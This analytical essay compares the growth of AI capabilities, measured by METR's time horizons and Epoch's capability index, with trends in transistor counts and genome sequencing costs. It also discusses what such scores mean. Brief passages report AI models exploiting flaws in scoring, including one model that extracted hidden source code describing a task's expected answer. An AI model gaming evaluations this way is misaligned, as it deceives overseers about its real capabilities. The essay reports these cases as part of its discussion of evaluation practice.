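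Epoch's approach is closer to Moore's, since Moore also plotted the design with the lowest cost per component. NHGRI's falls in between, since it recorded what large centres spent. The advertised price of a genome would be a closer match for the price of a benchmark score, but advertised prices don't form a continuous series back to 2001.

Zhu's index is also sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. When he removed benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into the models' training data, the ranking of models hardly changed, but the yearly rate moved by 0.49, two-thirds of its original value. AI is getting cheaper 0.4 to 4.4 times as fast as sequencing did, depending on the price index and the years of sequencing used. I would put most weight on the factor of 1.5 because it comes from comparing fixed results over similar lengths of time, but it is a rough figure.

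### How METR measures capability

The price of a fixed score doesn't show how much better the best models have become. The economist Tabarrok (2026) notes in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that AI is getting both "smarter and cheaper". The best-known measure of how much smarter is the 50% time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced it as the time skilled humans take to do tasks that a model succeeds at 50% of the time.

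METR first finds out how long each task takes a person. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years of experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of their successful attempts. For tasks without reliable human times, METR uses estimates.

It then gives an AI model the tools it needs and runs it six times on every task. Most tasks allow automatic scoring, but reviewers check suspicious runs in case the model has exploited a flaw in the scoring. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

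p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is its 50% time horizon, and β is how steeply its success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and β is 1, the model succeeds on two-thirds of one-hour tasks and one-third of four-hour tasks. Its 80% time horizon is 30 minutes.

A two-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model with this horizon is expected to succeed about half the time on two-hour tasks, but its success rate varies widely between tasks. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes by METR's original estimate. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always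 failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### From one hour to 27

In March 2025 the best public models had a time horizon of about an hour, and Kwa and colleagues found that this figure had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months by November 2026. Public models now reach up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, on a new set of harder tasks.

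Going from one hour to 27 hours in 20 months means doubling every 4.2 months, slightly slower than the reported trend. The difference is too small to matter, since METR measured the two figures with different tasks.

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) compares the seven-month doubling of AI's time horizon with Moore's law and calculates that AI would be over 1,000 times as capable within six years. If time horizon is a measure of capability, which is open to doubt, a 3.6-month doubling would give the same increase in three years.

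Some of the apparent speed-up comes from the choice of tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the task set from 170 to 228 tasks and measured 14 of its 33 models again. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, making the trend about a quarter faster even though the models had not changed. This was mainly because older models did worse on the new set and recent ones did better. The time-horizon estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%.

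Long tasks are a particular weakness. The enlarged set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five. Its estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was five hours and 20 minutes, with a confidence interval from just under three hours to just over 12. METR (2026) considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of statistical method. By May 2026 it was warning that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with that set, which is why the longer tasks in the November update matter.

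The doubling time is more reliable than the time horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. A systematic error as large as the variation in people's speeds would change every time horizon by a factor of 2.3, but no version of the analysis changed the doubling time by more than 10%. Multiplying every time horizon by the same factor shifts the trend line on a logarithmic scale without changing its slope, which determines the doubling time. The slope would change if the error grew with task length. This could happen if METR had assigned its stronger professionals to the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test for.

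Some doublings in the length of tasks AI can complete are harder than others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. They found that difficulty hardly changes between about two and 30 minutes and then rises almost steadily. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

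Models passed through that easy stretch mostly in 2023 and 2024, so it may have made progress look too fast in those years, but it can't explain the pace since then. By METR's revised estimates, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, had one of 320 minutes. The time horizon therefore doubled every 3.7 months between those two models, and all of that growth was above the 30-minute mark.

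These results mainly concern software. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields but very different time horizons. The November update also included tasks that require judgement, on which models did worse. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

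### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark can track progress for only a few years, because early models score close to zero and later ones close to 100%. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, or ECI, gets around this by merging many benchmarks into one scale. It uses item response theory, a method that also lets examiners compare students who sat different tests. In its basic form, the method predicts each score as

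score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's capability, b is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. Epoch estimates all three from the available scores. It can compare two models that were tested on different benchmarks, as long as other models' scores link those benchmarks. If one model was tested on an easy benchmark and another on a hard one, the scores of models tested on both show how much harder the second benchmark is.

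The ECI has no doubling time because its zero point is arbitrary, like that of the Celsius scale. A model with an ECI of 160 is not twice as capable as one with an ECI of 80. But equal steps on the scale multiply the odds of a correct answer on a given benchmark by the same factor. If one step raises a score from 20% to 50%, the next raises it to 80% and the one after that to 94%. So when the ECI rises linearly over time, the odds of success grow exponentially, at a rate that differs between benchmarks.

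Epoch AI (2026) finds that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Reasoning models work through a problem in many written steps before they answer. Models without this ability improved by 6 points a year. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, above the earlier trend for reasoning models.

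Epoch sets GPT-5 at 150 on the scale, so the best score has risen 24 points in the 15 months since its release, or about 19 points a year. This estimate is rough because it uses only two models, but it gives no sign of a slowdown.

### Has progress accelerated?

In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI tested whether progress had sped up on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning programming tasks. It fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure. The simplest was a single straight line, and the steepest was a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.

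They used hindcasts to compare the curves, as Farmer and Lafond did for older technologies, and judged each curve mainly on its predictions six months ahead. This guards against the common mistake of trusting a flexible curve because it fits the past closely, since it can still predict badly.

Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions for every measure except WeirdML. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. For WeirdML, a single straight line gave the best predictions. Epoch suggests this may be because the test gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting AI companies have not trained for. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before the reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

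The evidence that progress accelerated is strong for programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in both fields, so companies can train models by rewarding correct ones. Epoch warns that progress in other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

The form of this acceleration is less clear. Several curves whose rate keeps increasing predicted almost as well as two straight lines, which assume that the rate changed once and then stayed constant. The curves and the lines lead to very different forecasts. Claude Fable 5.2's score fits a further speed-up, but one model is too little evidence to conclude that there was one.

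Chips and sequencing show no common pattern in what happens after progress speeds up. The number of components on a chip at first doubled every year, then slowed to doubling every two years. Sequencing resembles AI more closely. The time it took for sequencing costs to halve fell from 19.5 months to 4.8 months with the new machines, a larger change than the one in METR's doubling time for AI. However, this faster decline lasted less than four years.

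### The rates side by side

The table lists the main rates from fastest to slowest, but a doubling in one unit may not be as large an advance as a doubling in another.

| Measure | Unit | Period | Logarithmic rate per year | Doubling or halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI: price of a fixed score (Roodman and Bye) | Dollars per question | 2023–2026 | 2.56 | 3.2 months |
| AI: time horizon, recent (Kinniment and colleagues) | Hours of skilled-human time | Trend reported in November 2026 | 2.31 | 3.6 months |
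| AI: price of a fixed score (Gundlach and colleagues) | Dollars to run a benchmark | Up to 2025 | 1.6 to 2.3 | 3.6 to 5.2 months |
| Sequencing: the burst | Dollars per genome | October 2007 – July 2011 | 1.74 | 4.8 months |
| AI: time horizon, original trend (Kwa and colleagues) | Hours of skilled-human time | 2019 – March 2025 | 1.19 | 7 months |
| AI: price at constant quality (Zhu) | Dollars per token | 2025–2026 | 0.73 | 11 months |
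| Chips: components per chip | Number | 1959–1975 | 0.69 | 12 months |
| Sequencing: whole series | Dollars per genome | September 2001 – May 2022 | 0.59 | 14 months |
| Chips: cost per transistor | Dollars | 37 yearly changes | 0.50 | 17 months |
| Chips: capacity of personal computers | Computations per second | 1975–2009 | 0.46 | 18 months |
| Chips: transistors in the largest packages | Number | 1971–2024 | 0.35 | 24 months |
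| Sequencing: after the last large drop | Dollars per genome | October 2015 – May 2022 | 0.13 | 63 months |
| Chips: transistors per area (TSMC) | Number per unit of area | 2025–2028, planned | 0.06 | 11 years |
| AI: ECI (Epoch AI) | Points | Since September 2024 | None | None; rises 14 points a year |

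## Do AI capability scores measure the same kind of thing as transistor counts and genome prices?

Anyone can count transistors or add up dollars. A chip with 200 billion transistors has twice as many as one with 100 billion, no matter who counts them. A benchmark score is also a count, of correct answers to questions somebody chose, but people read it as evidence of ability.

Test scores alone can show that one AI model is better than another, but not how much better, because the size of the lead depends on which questions the test includes. Suppose a model answers 40 questions out of 100 correctly, and its successor, which can do everything the old model can, answers 80. The new model looks twice as good. If 20 questions that both models can answer are replaced with 20 that neither can, the scores become 20 and 60, and the new model looks three times as good. If 20 questions that only the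 new model can answer are instead replaced with 20 that both can, the scores become 60 and 80, and the new model looks only a third better.

In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens named several kinds of measurement scale. An ordinal scale only ranks things, like places in a race. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal steps represent equal differences. A ratio scale also has a true zero, as length and money do, so "twice as much" makes sense. Transistor counts and genome prices are on ratio scales. To say that something grows exponentially is to make a claim about ratios. That claim has a clear meaning for chips and sequencing, but AI ability may have no unit in which to express it.

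The objection about units mainly concerns METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and mostly doesn't apply to the price of a fixed benchmark score. Roodman and Bye only needed to know that a later model matched an earlier score, and they measured the change in dollars. NHGRI did much the same with the price of a genome. Two models with equal scores may still differ in other ways, but so may two sequenced genomes, since some of the cheapest leave out difficult regions.

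### Is the growth in the ability or in the scale?

METR's time horizon has grown exponentially, but critics argue that this may reflect the choice to measure in hours more than it reflects AI progress. A test might have equal numbers of tasks at each length, with lengths doubling from one second to 36 hours. That range contains 17 doublings, so each time a model's time horizon doubles, the model solves about another 6% of the tasks. The same results would form a straight line on a graph of the share of tasks solved and an exponential curve on a graph of the time horizon.

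Which graph better describes ability depends on how ability relates to the time people need for a task, and that time probably exaggerates differences in ability. A fluent reader of Russian gets through a newspaper article in five minutes, while a beginner with a dictionary may need a whole day, but few people would conclude that the fluent reader knows a hundred times as much Russian. If the time people need grows exponentially with a task's difficulty, a model that improves by equal steps in the difficulty it can handle will have an exponentially growing time horizon.

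The ECI, by contrast, rises in a nearly straight line. But its units are no more natural, because they depend on Epoch's assumption that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve. Other curves can fit the scores about as well and would space the models differently.

A change in the tests can also look like a change in the models. Many of the benchmarks introduced since 2024 cover mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. METR's tasks also change in kind as they get longer, from single steps to many steps in a row. Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 95% to 98% adds three percentage points to its success rate on a single-step task, but 31 points on a 20-step task, from 36% to 67%. The speed-up that both measures show in 2024 may therefore be partly an effect of the tests, and the two don't confirm it independently. Changes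 in the tests could explain a one-time speed-up, but not the growth that followed.

Another objection is that exponential growth in ability would be absurd. Each doubling adds as much as all the growth before it, so the past few months of progress would equal the whole previous history of AI. Transistor counts grow the same way, and nobody finds that absurd, because they aren't meant to measure how good a computer is. The objection is a good reason to reject a claim like "AI will be 1,000 times as capable", but not the forecast that models will complete tasks 1,000 times as long.

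### What an hour of human work does and doesn't measure

Defenders of the time horizon reply that an hour is a real unit. Two hours are twice as long as one, and employers pay for labour by the hour. A 27-hour time horizon gives an employer some idea of what a model can do, even if nobody can define the model's ability.

Task length is measured in units of time, but it depends on who does the task. METR found that its own engineers were roughly ten times as fast as outside professionals at tasks that came from maintaining METR's code. The same task could therefore count as a half-hour task or a five-hour task. Nguyen and Fithian also showed that equal multiples of human time are not equal steps for a model.

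In January 2026 METR published a list of the limitations of its time horizon estimates, written by one of the original study's main authors. The estimates are imprecise, typically by a factor of two in either direction and by more for recent models. Judgement calls about how long tasks take humans add to the uncertainty. Using the ordinary average of human times instead of the geometric mean would increase estimated task lengths by about 25%, and ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts raises time horizons by 28% to 47%.

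The figures also depend heavily on the kind of work. Time horizons for mathematics are similar to those for software, but those for operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. Even within programming, human time doesn't always predict success. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between what a job paid and how often a model succeeded, although pay should roughly track hours of work.

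METR also warns that a 50% time horizon of two hours does not mean that people can hand over all their shorter tasks to the model. If checking a result takes 20% as long as doing the task, and a person has to redo every failure, a model that succeeds half the time saves an average of 30% of the person's time, because checking takes 20% and redoing failures takes 50%. A model that succeeds 80% of the time saves 60%. If checking takes half as long as the task, the model that succeeds half the time saves nothing.

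Some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, and METR can't measure time horizons at that level. Measuring a 99% time horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no broken ones. If 2% of the tasks were broken, every model's 99% time horizon would come out as zero. Very long time horizons are also hard to interpret, because METR's tasks are self-contained, while most projects that take people months involve other people. It is unclear whether a model with a three-year time horizon could do a job alone or would need regular feedback from a manager.

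The author still stands by the long-run growth rate, but concedes that a consistent error in estimates of how long people take to do long tasks could distort the acceleration measured in 2025.

The results are also getting more sensitive to METR's own choices as models solve more of the tasks. In March 2026 METR reported that correcting a statistical mistake had lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20% and affected older ones less. METR's (2026) result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. An evaluator can count such a run as a success, count it as a failure or leave it out, whereas counting transistors involves no such choice.

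### Do the scores carry over to ordinary work?

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people who share METR's graph often suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. That would require progress on tasks with checkable answers to carry over to work that doesn't have checkable answers.

In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues found that models were still weak at work that needs judgement, such as designing evaluations and scoring philosophical arguments. However, Newsroom America reports that METR rates the newest models, such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" on the design task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. These ratings are ordinal, so they show improvement but give no doubling time to compare with Moore's law. There are also few such tasks, as Faisal (2026) notes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of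 Human Work*, which makes it hard to predict how fast models will get better at them.

A model can be strong at one kind of work and weak at another. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 solved some software tasks that all previously tested public models had failed. But on a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information.

Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, replies that people confuse being worse at something with improving slowly. He thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are harder to check and is improving quickly at nearly all of them. Models can learn from slower and less exact feedback, and some of what they learn from checkable tasks carries over to harder-to-check ones. The distinction is sound, and METR's ratings are consistent with it. But Todd acknowledges that research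 taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average, and designing an evaluation draws on the first two.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a more direct way to measure usefulness. METR randomly assigned people to use either Anthropic's Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave them eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that trains an AI model. With Fable 5, they needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Hours saved are on a ratio scale, and the working time counted includes writing instructions and checking results. So far, though, this is a pilot with only one task, whose outcome can be measured with a clock.

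### Are real time horizons 33 times shorter?

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam, an author and investor, tried to measure the gap between tests and ordinary work. He used models' ECI scores to estimate their time horizons on METR's tasks, then compared these estimates with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. The estimates and internal figures are all for an 80% success rate. The internal figures in the table come from Faisal, and the estimates are those figures multiplied by Naam's ratios.

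| | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon on internal work | 16 minutes (adjusted) | 9 minutes |
| Estimate from the model's ECI score | About 9 hours | About 6 hours |
| Ratio | 33 | 41 |
| Ratio for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress | 111 | 114 |

The company figures come from documents with other purposes. Google's is from the model card, or technical description, of its Gemini 4 Argon model. OpenAI's is from *Research acceleration* (2026), a study of how coding agents affect the company's research, which also covers how researchers spend their time, how much code they change and how many experiments they run. OpenAI's employees chose the tasks in its data because they needed the work done, whereas METR chose its tasks to test models. That makes OpenAI's internal data valuable, but it also means that the two time horizons differ in more than how realistic their tasks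 are.

Part of the gap comes from the extrapolation. Naam puts the best 80% time horizon at 26.7 hours in September 2026. METR's figure for public models in November was up to 27 hours, but at a 50% success rate, and the 80% time horizon must be shorter. If success falls with task length as in the simplest version of METR's curve, the 80% time horizon is a quarter as long, or about seven hours, which is still roughly 25 times OpenAI's 16 minutes.

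The choice of an 80% success rate matters even more. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. If that figure and the 16 minutes describe similar work, the 50% time horizon inside OpenAI is a little over two hours, and METR's 27 hours is about 12 times as long, instead of 25 or 33 times.

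The gap is smaller at 50% because OpenAI's agents also fail at many short tasks, so something other than length must be making them fail. Udinmwen reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). Some requests may also be impossible. If one task in ten can't be done as asked, an agent has to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. If one in five can't, it has to complete all the others to have an 80% time horizon above zero.

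The human times may not be comparable either. METR's outside professionals were unfamiliar with the code they worked on. If OpenAI's task lengths reflect how long its own researchers would take, the tenfold difference METR found among its engineers could account for most of the gap. A task that takes an insider 16 minutes might take an outsider more than two and a half hours.

A forecast depends less on the size of the gap than on whether it is growing. At one doubling every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so ordinary work would be a year and a half behind METR's tasks. That is close to Todd's estimate of a couple of years. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal time horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations, and Faisal reports that the gap has roughly tripled since June. On METR's trend, the time horizon would have grown only 2.2-fold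 in four months and 2.6-fold in five. The gap could have tripled that quickly only if the internal time horizon barely grew or fell, or if the extrapolated one rose faster than METR's trend.

The internal tasks also change over time, unlike those in a fixed test. In an earlier post, from September, OpenAI wrote that its agents were handling increasingly complex tasks and succeeding more often. If researchers respond to better agents by giving them harder work of the same length, the measured time horizon can stay flat even as the agents improve. Naam's comparison is good evidence that an extrapolated 80% time horizon greatly overstates the length of task someone can safely hand to an agent today, but it is much weaker evidence that progress on real work is slow.

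### The same gap in chips and genomes

Transistor counts and genome prices have proper units, but they were also poor guides to what people wanted from the technology. Transistor counts kept rising after 2003, but the performance of a single processor did not keep up. Hennessy and David Patterson's textbook *Computer Architecture* puts growth in single-processor performance at 52% a year from 1986 to 2003, 23% until 2011, 12% until 2015 and about 3.5% after that. The doubling time went from 20 months to 20 years. Someone who extrapolated transistor counts in 2003 would have predicted later counts well, but would have greatly overestimated how much faster an old accounting program would run if they had assumed its speed would rise at the same rate.

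In medicine, research tools improved while the number of new drugs per dollar fell. *Diagnosing the Decline in Pharmaceutical R&D Efficiency* (Scannell et al., 2012) found that the number of new drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950, a fall of around 80-fold. The paper called this trend Eroom's law, after Moore's law, with "Moore" spelled backwards. Meanwhile, DNA sequencing had become more than a billion times faster since the 1970s, and the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year had risen about 800-fold.

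Scannell and colleagues offered several explanations. A new drug has to improve on all the older ones, many of which are now cheap. Regulators became more cautious, and companies added staff and spending with little result. They also suspected that the industry had overrated fast laboratory methods, which improve only one step of a long process. If sequencing makes up 1% of the cost of developing a drug, for example, making it free would save only that 1%.

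Cheap genomes did not cause this decline, most of which came before 2007. The data also ended around 2010, too early to show what cheap genomes could do, since a drug often takes more than ten years to develop. *Breaking Eroom's Law* (Ringel, Scannell and colleagues, 2020) reported that the decline had stopped around 2010 and that productivity had begun to recover. That was too early for cheap sequencing to be the cause, but genetics does help companies choose what to work on. *Refining the Impact of Genetic Evidence on Clinical Success* (Minikel and colleagues, 2024) found that drug programmes with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to succeed as those without it.

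Patients benefited sooner where the work was mostly reading DNA, but even there a readable genome often didn't lead to a diagnosis or a change in care. In a pilot study published in 2021, Britain's 100,000 Genomes Project sequenced people with rare diseases and found a genetic diagnosis for about a quarter of them. About a quarter of those diagnoses immediately affected the care of the patients or their relatives.

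### Forecasting capability and forecasting its effects

A forecaster can extrapolate the time horizon on tasks like METR's the same way Farmer and Lafond extrapolated costs. A prediction that the time horizon will reach 200 hours by a certain date has a definite meaning, and METR could check it if it kept its tasks and methods consistent. The forecaster can make this prediction without believing that a model with a 200-hour time horizon would be seven times as capable as one with a 27-hour time horizon.

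To predict economic effects, a forecaster also needs to know how much of a job consists of such tasks, how reliable the model has to be, how long people spend checking its work and how quickly employers reorganise around it. None of these necessarily changes at the same pace as the time horizon. OpenAI similarly expects its overall research progress to lag behind its counts of code and experiments because of many potential bottlenecks.

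Forecasters can also underestimate a technology if they measure only how well it does existing tasks. After 2005, adding transistors to chips did little to speed up single programs, but the extra transistors later proved ideal for neural networks, which became their most valuable use.

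## Can the data show in advance when an exponential will end?

Progress that follows an S-curve gives little warning before it slows. In February 2026 three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons and found that AI had already passed the curve's midpoint. The time horizons of new models soon rose above the curve, but the researchers were right that the data available to them could not rule out a plateau.

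### How an S-curve hides its ceiling

Let x be the current level of a logistic curve, L its ceiling, and E the exponential curve that it follows while it is far below the ceiling. The logistic formula can then be rearranged as

1/x = 1/E + 1/L

Multiplying by x gives 1 = x/E + x/L, and therefore

(E − x)/E = x/L

The left side is the fraction by which the S-curve falls short of the exponential, and the right side is the fraction of the ceiling it has reached. At a tenth of the ceiling, the S-curve is 10% below the exponential, and at half the ceiling it is 50% below. The growth rate falls by the same fraction, from r at the start to r(1 − x/L).

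The last column of the table assumes a doubling time of 3.6 months, METR's latest figure for time horizons.

| Share of the ceiling reached | Exponential divided by S-curve | Growth rate, compared with the start | Time from the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 99% | 24 months before |
| 10% | 1.11 | 90% | 11 months before |
| 25% | 1.33 | 75% | 6 months before |
| 50% | 2 | 50% | At the midpoint |
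| 75% | 4 | 25% | 6 months after |
| 90% | 10 | 10% | 11 months after |

Faster growth also leaves less time to notice a slowdown. A technology that doubles every two years, as chips did, takes more than six years to go from a tenth of its ceiling to half of it. At the rate AI's time horizon is growing, the same rise would take 11 months, and METR may test only a handful of leading models in that time.

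In practice the slowdown is even harder to see, because forecasters don't know the exponential curve E and have to estimate it from the same data. The fitted exponential will grow slightly more slowly than E, so the data will fall less far below it.

### How precise are the time horizons?

A twofold shortfall is about as large as the usual uncertainty in a single time horizon, and some estimates are much less precise. METR (2026) reports a first estimate of four hours and 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from one hour and 49 minutes to 20 hours and 25 minutes. The larger task set METR introduced in January lowered the upper limit from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate.

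Those intervals don't cover every source of error. METR found that other reasonable ways of fitting a model's results could lower recent 50% time horizons by up to 35%. An S-curve that has reached 35% of its ceiling is also 35% below the exponential it followed early on.

*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a critical post, points out that the time-horizon intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months after GPT-4, and the post calls it obviously more capable. If the time horizon doubled every seven months, it should have grown more than fourfold in that time.

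ErnestScribbler's reanalysis confirmed that the trend is much more precise than any single estimate. A lasting slowdown would therefore show up in the trend, but only after companies had released several models during the slowdown.

The height of the ceiling is much harder to estimate. By the formula above, the ceiling L is the current value x divided by the shortfall. Suppose the best model has a time horizon of five hours. If that is 50% below the exponential, the ceiling is 10 hours. If it is 10% below, the ceiling is 50 hours, and if it is 1% below, 500 hours. If it is exactly on the exponential, the data show no ceiling. If the five-hour measurement were off by a factor of two, any of these answers would be possible.

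One reason METR gives for not fitting a logistic curve to its trend is that it has seen no slowdown. With data from only the left side of the curve, it says, small differences produce "wildly different asymptotes".

The date of the slowdown is less uncertain than the height of the ceiling. A ceiling of 500 hours is 50 times as high as one of 10 hours, but at a doubling every 3.6 months, growth would reach it only about 20 months later. So a forecaster who estimated AI's ceiling to within a factor of ten by some other means would know the date of the slowdown to within about a year.

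### An S-curve fitted to METR's data

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued that METR had dismissed a plateau too quickly. Kwa and colleagues at METR had considered an S-curve in an appendix and reported that its inflection point lay far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to newer data on 15 models, each state of the art when released, from GPT-2 (February 2019) to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025). The curve's inflection point fell on June 6, 2025, eight months before they published.

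A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, so it can at most double after that. METR originally estimated time horizons of about an hour and a half to two and a quarter hours for the leading models of spring and summer 2025, so the fitted ceiling must have been around four hours.

METR fitted nearly the same data as Ge and colleagues but minimised a different error. METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the time horizon, so missing by a factor of two counts equally for every model. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in the time horizon itself. Suppose a curve gives four seconds for a model whose time horizon is two seconds, and 80 minutes for one whose time horizon is 160 minutes. Both are wrong by a factor of two, but the second squared error is almost six million times as large. The fit therefore depends on the few newest models, and the early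 ones have almost no influence. The newest models' time horizons had risen by roughly equal amounts per month since late 2024, which resembles the nearly straight middle of an S-curve.

METR's uncertainty is about a factor of two whatever the time horizon, so the longest horizons have the largest errors in hours. Fitting in hours gives those estimates the most weight. Proportional errors like these are a standard reason to work with logarithms, though someone who cares mainly about the latest models might defend fitting in hours.

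METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results, but that curve describes how success falls as tasks get longer, so it doesn't assume any particular trend over time. Nguyen and Fithian note that release dates play no part in estimating the time horizons, so the exponential growth is "entirely empirical".

Ge and colleagues also proposed a model with two parts:

time horizon = γ₁ × base ability × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning ability)

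Base ability comes from a model's size, data and ordinary training. Reasoning ability counts only for models trained to reason, beginning with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. Each follows its own S-curve, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. In the fitted version, base ability passed its inflection point on November 21, 2024, and reasoning ability was due to pass its own on June 6, 2026. On this account, total progress looked like one unbroken exponential because AI companies found the second source of progress just as they had exhausted much of the first.

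The paper compares the fits by their mean squared error. The simple S-curve has an error of 27 and METR's exponential 340. The two-part model has an error of 204 with S-curves and 2,875 with exponentials. These errors are weak evidence about which shape is right. METR's exponential is a special case of the two-part exponential, with the reasoning term set to zero, so the two-part version could not have had a larger error if both had been fitted to minimise the same error. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair for this reason. They also tested every curve on the data used to fit it, whereas Epoch AI judged its curves mainly on predictions six months ahead.

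### What happened to the forecast

Before the paper appeared, METR had already published an estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 that was above the ceiling implied by the simple S-curve. The estimate, published in December 2025, was four hours and 49 minutes, with a wide interval that extended well below the ceiling. Ge and colleagues did not include that model.

METR added Claude Opus 4.6 on February 20, 2026, eleven days after the date on the paper. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the model's time horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's set then had 19 software tasks that it estimated would take people more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably.

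Part of that jump came from METR's new task set, which had raised GPT-5's time horizon by 55%. Raising the ceiling by the same percentage would put it at about six hours, just inside the interval for Claude Opus 4.6. But in November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. They used another new task set, but that change would have to account for more than a fourfold difference for the ceiling to be correct.

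The two-part model is harder to judge because its projection stayed close to METR's seven-month exponential until July 2026. That exponential started at about an hour in March 2025, so it reaches about five hours in July 2026. If base ability had little left to add by then, reasoning could at most double the total, to roughly ten hours. The November results are well above that too.

METR's old exponential also did badly. It gives a time horizon of about seven hours for November 2026, roughly a quarter of the measured 27. The simple extrapolation turned out too low in the nine months after Ge and colleagues warned that people were extrapolating too confidently.

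A separate test supports the same conclusion. *WeirdML Time Horizons* estimates time horizons for an unusual set of machine-learning tasks, using a language model's predictions of how long each would take a person. The best result rose from 11.8 hours in June 2025 to 37.7 hours in February 2026. This 3.2-fold increase is more than the doubling that a logistic curve allows after its inflection point, and more than the 2.7-fold increase allowed by the Gompertz curve, a common S-curve that bends earlier. The intervals around the two figures are wide and the human times are only predictions, so this is only supporting evidence.

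An S-curve also requires growth to slow down after its midpoint. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that progress at one company was speeding up. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't check this estimate properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The best evidence of a slowdown is Naam's figures for work inside OpenAI. These grew slowly between June and October 2026, but they cover only a few months and a changing mix of tasks.

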